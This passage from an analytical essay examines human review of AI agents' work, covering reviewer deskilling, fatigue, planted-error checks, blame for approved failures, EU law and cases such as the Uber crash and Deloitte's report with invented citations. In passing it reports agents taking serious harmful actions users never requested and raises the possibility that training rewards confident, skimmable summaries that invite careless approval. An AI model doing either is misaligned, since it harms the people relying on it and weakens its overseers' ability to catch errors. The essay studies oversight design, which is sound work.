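A user who stops reading prompts may start supervising in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

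These results suggest that experienced users stop approving each action but still pay attention and step in when something looks wrong. But part of the rise in interruptions may come from the change in settings, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) notes that the default settings asked for approval of every file write and shell command, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people who always wanted fewer prompts and took a while to change the setting.

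Knowing which actions users interrupt would be more useful. If they step in because the agent is slow or has misunderstood what they want, the extra interruptions are weak evidence about safety. Interrupting also comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone. A user might stop the supplier agent when it opens the wrong website, but not in the moment after it decides to email the wrong person and before it sends the email.

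Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. This suggests that users who give up manual approval for the automatic check lose little protection. But users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a product to promote.

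### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial processes automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But an operator who rarely controls the process by hand gets out of practice and loses track of what the process is doing. The machine will probably fail in an unusual situation, so the out-of-practice operator then needs more skill than before. Bainbridge also drew on Mackworth's research to argue that people can't stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens.

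Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To oversee an agent well, a person has to stay attentive, know what the agent is doing and understand the work.
2. People keep these abilities by using them.
3. A capable agent rarely needs help, so the person mostly reads and approves.
4. She gradually loses attention, awareness of the task and skill in the work itself.
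5. When the agent makes a serious mistake, she is poorly prepared to notice it or take over.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to judge or train their systems. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, training may reward agents for confident, skimmable summaries, which make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed from start to finish.

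The fourth step is the weakest because much of the evidence concerns people who use AI rather than people who review its work. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between parts of the brain. These findings do not show that such people would miss more errors in a supplier list.

A better test comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations. In the three months afterward, that rate fell to 22.4%, a difference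 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a large drop for experienced doctors in such a short time. It doesn't prove that they lost skill, because the study compared different patients before and after, and the doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have changed too. The study measured how well doctors worked without the AI, not how well they caught its mistakes, but finding a growth that the AI missed takes much the same ability.

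The evidence that skill in the work matters for review is more direct. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped people fix silent defects, but experience with agents didn't. An office manager who stops buying boxes may therefore be unable to make up for the lost practice by supervising agents.

Some people move their attention to decisions where it may do more good. Claude Code users object to plans far more often than to single commands, and experienced users interrupt more. This partly supports the objection that oversight changes form and people will adapt. Few spreadsheet users can still do long division quickly, for example, and they hardly need to. Mitchell and colleagues answer a similar objection about search engines by saying that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that they are expected to authorize,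 often in the middle of a long plan.

Reviewers can lose some skills without reviewing any worse, but they need to keep others. An office manager who checks an agent's price lists doesn't need to be quick at typing forty prices into a spreadsheet, but she does need to know that a printed box listed at the price of a plain one is suspicious. She probably learned that by buying boxes, and a new employee who has only approved the agent's lists may never learn it.

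Practice with feedback can also make reviewers better, at least in the short term. The programmers in that experiment fixed more silent defects once they had seen their earlier results. Most reviewers at work get very little feedback, even though they review often.

### Rotation, breaks, planted errors and written reasons

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers attentive. Most are proposals that draw on research from other fields, so the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

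Good laboratory evidence supports taking breaks to counter tiredness. In Mackworth's research, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't show the usual decline. A reviewer can also easily take a break from checking a supplier list that can wait until the afternoon. But the mammogram trial suggests that tiredness may not impair performance much in some skilled work, and a rested reviewer still faces the same familiar prompts and rare faults.

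Teams could use rotation in two ways. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting the share of the agents' code that any one person reviews. They didn't test this, and it could backfire because a newcomer doesn't yet know the agent's typical mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between doing a task with AI and doing it without, which is meant to limit the loss of skill. The firm could try this by having the manager make every tenth supplier list herself. Each of those lists would take 240 minutes, compared with 45 for the agent's work and her review, so the extra practice would add about 20 minutes per list on average. The Polish study gives a reason to try this, because the doctors got worse, but also a reason for doubt, because they were still doing some examinations without AI.

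Planting errors for reviewers to find has the most relevant evidence, at least for rare faults. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and some of the benefit lasted when people returned to rare targets without feedback. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

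Planting errors in an agent's work could be worth the extra reviewing. Suppose 10 in 1,000 jobs are faulty, and the reviewer misses 30% of them, as people did in the search for rare tools. If the firm adds 100 jobs with planted faults, about a tenth of the jobs she sees are faulty. If her miss rate then drops to 16%, she catches 8.4 of the 10 real faults instead of 7. Each additional real fault caught takes about 71 extra reviews, half the 143 reviews per fault she needed before. This calculation assumes that people miss wrong prices at the same rates as tools in a picture, and that she can't tell the planted errors from the real ones.

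Planting errors also lets the firm test whether a reviewer is still paying attention instead of guessing from her approval rate. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals for a second look, but long runs are normal when most work is fine. If 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve all of any given 50 prompts about 22% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance instead of improving oversight.

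Only indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to write reasons. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers what assumption an approval rests on, or having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The closest evidence comes from the pop-up experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which designs that made people wait or interact with the important text got more of them to respond to the change and remained more effective after many repetitions. Waiting or interacting with text is not the same as writing a reason, though, and people could come to type "looks fine" as automatically as they click "approve".

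It might be better to ask the reviewer a question she can answer only by looking at the source. For a supplier list, the software could pick a few rows at random and ask her to type in the price and unit from each supplier's page. If that added 40 seconds to each review, 200 reviews would take an extra 2.2 hours. She might also dislike the extra step, because Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to prefer systems that make them think less, even when more demanding ones reduce their overreliance on AI.

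Asking for fewer approvals may be more effective. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects and accepted them as a group. It still prompts the user immediately about access to sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, so preventing the damage still depended on the user noticing the problem in the final review.

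## Who answers for an error that passed review

Some faults will get past even an attentive reviewer, so the sixth premise includes the condition that someone answers for them. Answering for an error can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, owing compensation, or having to explain what happened and put it right. These don't always go together. If a small child kicks a ball through a neighbor's window, the child caused the damage, but the parents may pay for the glass even if nobody deserves blame.

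Suppose the office manager's agent records that a supplier's boxes are safe for food, but the certificate on the supplier's website covers a different range. The manager pays a hybrid service for an expert review, and the expert approves the list after two minutes. The firm then spends €20,000 on boxes it can't use or return.

| | Cause | Blame | Compensation | Explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
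| The agent's developer | Its agent misread the certificate | Depends on whether it knew of such errors and warned customers | Depends on its contract with the client | Can look for the fault in the agent and fix it |
| The service | It chose the reviewer and set her time and fee | Considerable, if it allowed her only two minutes | Depends on its terms | Can find out how the review went and redo it |
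| The reviewer | She approved the list | Depends on whether she could have done a proper review | Depends on her contract and on national law | Can describe what she checked |
| The client | It placed the order without testing a box | Some, if it never told anyone that the boxes were for food | Bears whatever it can't recover | Can warn customers and change how it orders |

All four parties appear under "cause" because the loss might not have happened if any one of them had acted differently. So causation alone can't settle who should pay. Whether the reviewer deserves blame depends largely on why she took two minutes. She may have had an hour and wanted to finish early, or the service may have given her thirty lists to approve before lunch.

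### The moral crumple zone

The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because her name is next to the approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term for cases in which a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

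One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged that night.

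Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots took over. They raised the nose until the plane stalled. The nose was then so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

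Elish points out that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, officially only the pilot has failed. An approval prompt can shift blame to the user in the same way. If a user approves a script that wipes a drive, the developer can truthfully say that the agent asked first, even if the prompt never showed what the script would do.

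The concept doesn't imply that operators are innocent. Elish accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The article examines how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. It draws on a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often people blame the wrong person.

Elish also discusses a counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had spent months tracing the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly right after highly publicized accidents, when people want an explanation and the investigation has barely begun.

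### The Uber crash in Arizona

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarizes the investigation by the US transport safety agency, whose full report reconstructs the last six seconds:

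| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision, then holds back any response for one second, as designed | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

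Uber's engineers had not designed the system to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also didn't brake hard in an emergency, because Uber relied on the operator to do that. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. In a simulation that Volvo ran for the NTSB, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

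The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, authorities said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program. She was first charged with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges because a prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" (Fortune, 2019). The company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test program.

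Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She could have braked at any time, and investigators found that visibility at the site was much better than the released video suggests. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. A reviewer who never opens the file she was given is in a similar position, and it's fair to blame her.

But Uber could have expected an operator's attention to slip. Vasquez had driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she was alone in the car. If people who approve similar prompts all day become habituated, it's not surprising that someone watching a car that rarely needs help would too. Vasquez's blame doesn't reduce Uber's, although only she was convicted.

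### When it is fair to blame a reviewer

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied blame to what a person could control and what she knew or should have known. For a reviewer, that suggests four conditions for blame, drawn from the six premises: competence, time, information and the authority to refuse. In the €20,000 case, the reviewer would have to know how food certificates work, have more than a couple of minutes, see the certificate itself, and be able to reject the list.

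A reviewer may have the authority to reject work in name only. If the service pays her only for approved lists, or lowers her rating when a client complains about a delay, she can click "reject" but has good reason not to.

A missing condition, such as expertise or time, doesn't always excuse the reviewer, because she may have created the problem herself. An expert who claims to understand food packaging when she doesn't can't later plead ignorance. If she takes on 300 reviews a day to earn more, the lack of time is largely her own doing. It is different if the service assigned her the 300 reviews and would have dropped her for refusing.

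One could object that reviewers will stop looking if they can always find an excuse. This is a reasonable worry, and a little arithmetic shows when it applies. Let *c* be the cost to the reviewer of a careful check, *p* the probability that it will catch a fault she would otherwise miss, *t* the probability that someone traces a missed fault to her, and *F* what she then loses. If she cares only about money, she will do the careful check when:

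*p* × *t* × *F* > *c*

Suppose the careful check takes 20 extra minutes and she values her time at €30 an hour, so *c* is €10. A quarter of her jobs are faulty, and she catches 60% of the faults with a careful check but only 10% with a quick glance, so *p* is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 0.125. If clients trace one missed fault in ten, the penalty has to exceed €800 to make the careful check worth her time. If they trace eight in ten, it only has to exceed €100. Most experts presumably also take some pride in their work, so the penalties needed could be lower.

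However, a penalty for every traced fault also penalizes the careful reviewer. In 200 reviews with 50 faulty jobs, she catches 30 and misses 20. At either combination of penalty and tracing rate, she would pay about €1,600, or €8 per review, even though she did everything she was supposed to. She could avoid most of it by rejecting every doubtful list, but the client would then get a great many false alarms.

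It makes more sense to penalize her for skipping an agreed check than for missing a fault. She would then have a reason to open the certificate but would face no penalty if she read it properly and the fault lay elsewhere. This answers the objection reasonably well, but only if someone can find out afterward whether she opened it.

### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act describe human oversight in some detail, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that compiles lists of box suppliers wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

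Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them.

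These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 cover most of the conditions for fair blame, but they impose the duties on organizations. If a firm assigns oversight to an untrained freelancer, the firm may break the law, but the freelancer doesn't. She would have a deployer's duties only if she used a high-risk system in her own business. Neither article entitles a client to compensation for a bad review.

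The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including AI and other software. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defective agent destroys a family's private photos, for example, the family may have a claim against the developer.

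The office manager's firm couldn't use the directive to recover its €20,000. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The directive does limit how far a manufacturer can shift liability to the reviewer. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that someone else's mistake also contributed, though it might try to recover part of the money from that person under national law.

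Data protection law is the best place to look for a legal test of whether a review is real. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer can't avoid this restriction by having someone click "approve" on each automated rejection of a job application. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

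The test sets no minimum review time, but approving a forty-page file in two minutes would be strong evidence that the reviewer hadn't considered everything. The duty again falls on the organization. If the review turns out to be a formality, the employer has made an automated decision, and the reviewer hasn't broken Article 22.

So none of these three laws is aimed at a freelance reviewer. Her obligations depend mostly on her contract and national negligence law, and, if she is a lawyer or auditor, on the rules of her profession.

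### Deloitte's partial refund

In 2025, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte had to answer for a faulty report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had hired it in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The fault came from ordinary generative AI tools and not, as far as anyone has reported, from an agent. The case is still useful because both Deloitte and the department had a chance to check the work.

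Emails released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that its staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before the final report was due. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers. Nobody had flagged that some of the cited works didn't exist. The staff had done a generic check, like confirming that the supplier spreadsheet has forty rows.

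In August, a welfare academic found the invented works and a journalist asked the department about them. One was a supposed book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which the report cited on five pages. Five days later, the journalist asked about a court case. The report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs. The department went through the references one by one only after that, marking each as accurate or in need of review.

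According to a letter in another release by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department had agreed to the use of AI for analyzing computer code, but Deloitte had also used it to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors and acknowledged that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked Deloitte to return the final installment of A$97,587.11 because that payment depended on a report of professional quality.

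Deloitte refunded part of its fee, as CFO Dive reported. The refund was roughly 22% of the contract's original value of about A$440,000. Deloitte also had to carry out a second review, led by its chief risk officer, and correct the report, though it maintained that the errors didn't affect the findings. The department lost some credibility and the hours its staff spent checking references.

The payment schedule, not an estimate of harm, determined the size of the refund. If the final installment had been half as large, Deloitte might have repaid half as much for the same errors.

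Deloitte fixed the errors sooner than it explained them. According to the department, Deloitte's staff apologized at once but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations, without mentioning AI. In its closing letter, the firm mentioned the approved use of AI on computer code but not using AI on the citations. The department removed the names of Deloitte's staff before releasing the documents, so the public can't tell who approved the references or whether that person faced any consequences.

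### What hybrid services promise

A client of a hybrid service usually has much less bargaining power than a government department, so the terms matter more. Toloka promises a comprehensive quality review of every Tendem result before delivery. *Tendem by Toloka*, a Product Hunt listing for people looking for new software, goes further and calls the results "complete, accurate, and ready to act on".

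These are different promises. In the €20,000 case, the service could argue that it kept the promise of a review because an expert looked at the list, but it didn't deliver an accurate list. Toloka's own test also supports only the weaker promise, since about a quarter of Tendem's results weren't ready for a client. Neither promise settles who pays for the useless boxes or whether the client may know who the reviewer was. The manager should look for both answers in the contract that covers her order before she relies on the service.

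She also has to be sure she is reading the right contract. Toloka's (2025) self-service agreement for clients concerns data labeling and data gathering, which isn't the same as having an expert check an agent's work. Toloka's terms for freelancers define a task by its instructions, inputs, acceptance criteria and quality expectations. If a reviewer's task were defined the same way and the criteria didn't mention food certificates, the reviewer could reasonably reply that she had done the job she accepted.

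A smaller service may have no one able to pay for an error. patxin's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover a platform through which agents send very small tasks to "qualified human experts". The terms define such an expert as a person who registers to do the tasks, without requiring any qualification. They name one individual as the operator. A right to €20,000 is worth little if the person who owes it has neither the money nor insurance.

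Some developers' terms shift responsibility for review toward the client. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, require customers to judge whether its output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. Customers also agree that nobody should rely on its factual claims without checking them independently. If the supplier agent came with similar terms, the developer would argue that the client had agreed to check the certificate, while the client would argue that it had paid someone else to check it.

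A service may hesitate to guarantee the result because the guarantee can cost more than the client pays for the job. If one review in 200 leads to a €20,000 loss, a full guarantee costs an average of €100 per review, which is more than the price of a typical Tendem job. Refunding the fee is much cheaper for the service, but it would leave the office manager's firm with nearly all the loss. A client with a lot at stake may do better to pay for a more thorough review or buy insurance.

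### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A firm can also decide in advance who answers for an error by requiring a named person to sign off on the work. Amazon appeared to do this in March 2026, after a series of failures on its shopping website, including one that lasted six hours. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, wrote that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes before deployment.

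Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague to approve such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

The press accounts don't fully agree with this. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website. That phrase could mean several things other than a sign-off rule. Amazon has an obvious interest in playing down the role of AI, but the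 evidence that it adopted the widely reported rule is weak.

In the one incident that Amazon does link to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and called the mistake a "user error". This sounds a lot like a moral crumple zone, since the tool gave the advice and someone had left the old page in place. But Amazon also said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have, and it updated its internal guidance. The engineer may also have had time to check the advice, but outsiders can't tell.

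A sign-off rule would make it clear who has to explain a failure, but it would prevent failures only if the senior engineers had time to read the changes. At the software company whose developers each opened about 44 pull requests a month, a senior engineer responsible for ten colleagues would have to approve about 21 changes per working day. At 15 minutes each, that would take over five hours. If she could spare only one hour, the rule would mainly assign blame, because she would have less than three minutes to review each change.

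### A record that could trace the error

Many approval systems could easily record just a name, a time and the word "approved". That is enough to blame the reviewer but not to find out why she missed the fault. To trace the certificate error, the service would need a fuller record of the review:

| What to record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the list and every source on the reviewer's screen | Whether she could have seen that the certificate covered other boxes |
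| When she opened each item and how long she had it open | Whether any of the two minutes went to the certificate |
| Each claim she checked, the source she used and what she found | Whether she compared the certificate with the right range of boxes |
| Her instructions, time limit, fee and number of reviews that day | Whether the service made a proper check possible |
| Whether she could reject the list, ask for more time or decline the job, and what this would have cost her | Whether she was free to refuse |
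| Her relevant qualifications and why the service chose her | Whether she was competent to judge the certificate |
| The agent's version, its trace and any changes after the approval | Whether the error came from the agent or from a later edit |

The service should fill in most of this record automatically and save it when the review ends. Three months later, a reviewer trying to remember one list out of 200 will probably describe what she usually does. The client and the reviewer should both be able to get a copy of it, because the service might otherwise withhold an entry showing that it allowed only two minutes for the review.

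Parts of this record already exist elsewhere. After the Deloitte errors were discovered, the Australian department's staff made a spreadsheet with a row for every reference, each containing a finding, notes and often a link to the source. Anyone who had made the same spreadsheet before publication would have found that the Crawford book was missing. In the Uber case, investigators could compare what the car had detected with where Vasquez was looking because the car had recorded both. Without the detection data, they might have known only that she was looking down, and not that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.

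Time on screen is weak evidence by itself of how carefully a reviewer checked a certificate. She can leave it open without reading it, and an expert may need only ten seconds to see that it covers the wrong boxes. Notes on what she compared are more informative, though she could invent them. The service could check a few of these notes by asking another expert to repeat the comparison.

For a supplier list, the service can learn most of what it needs from the files the reviewer opened and the checks she wrote down; recording her gaze or every keystroke would go too far. Noting ten checks at 15 seconds each takes two and a half minutes, so she couldn't complete the record honestly in a two-minute review.
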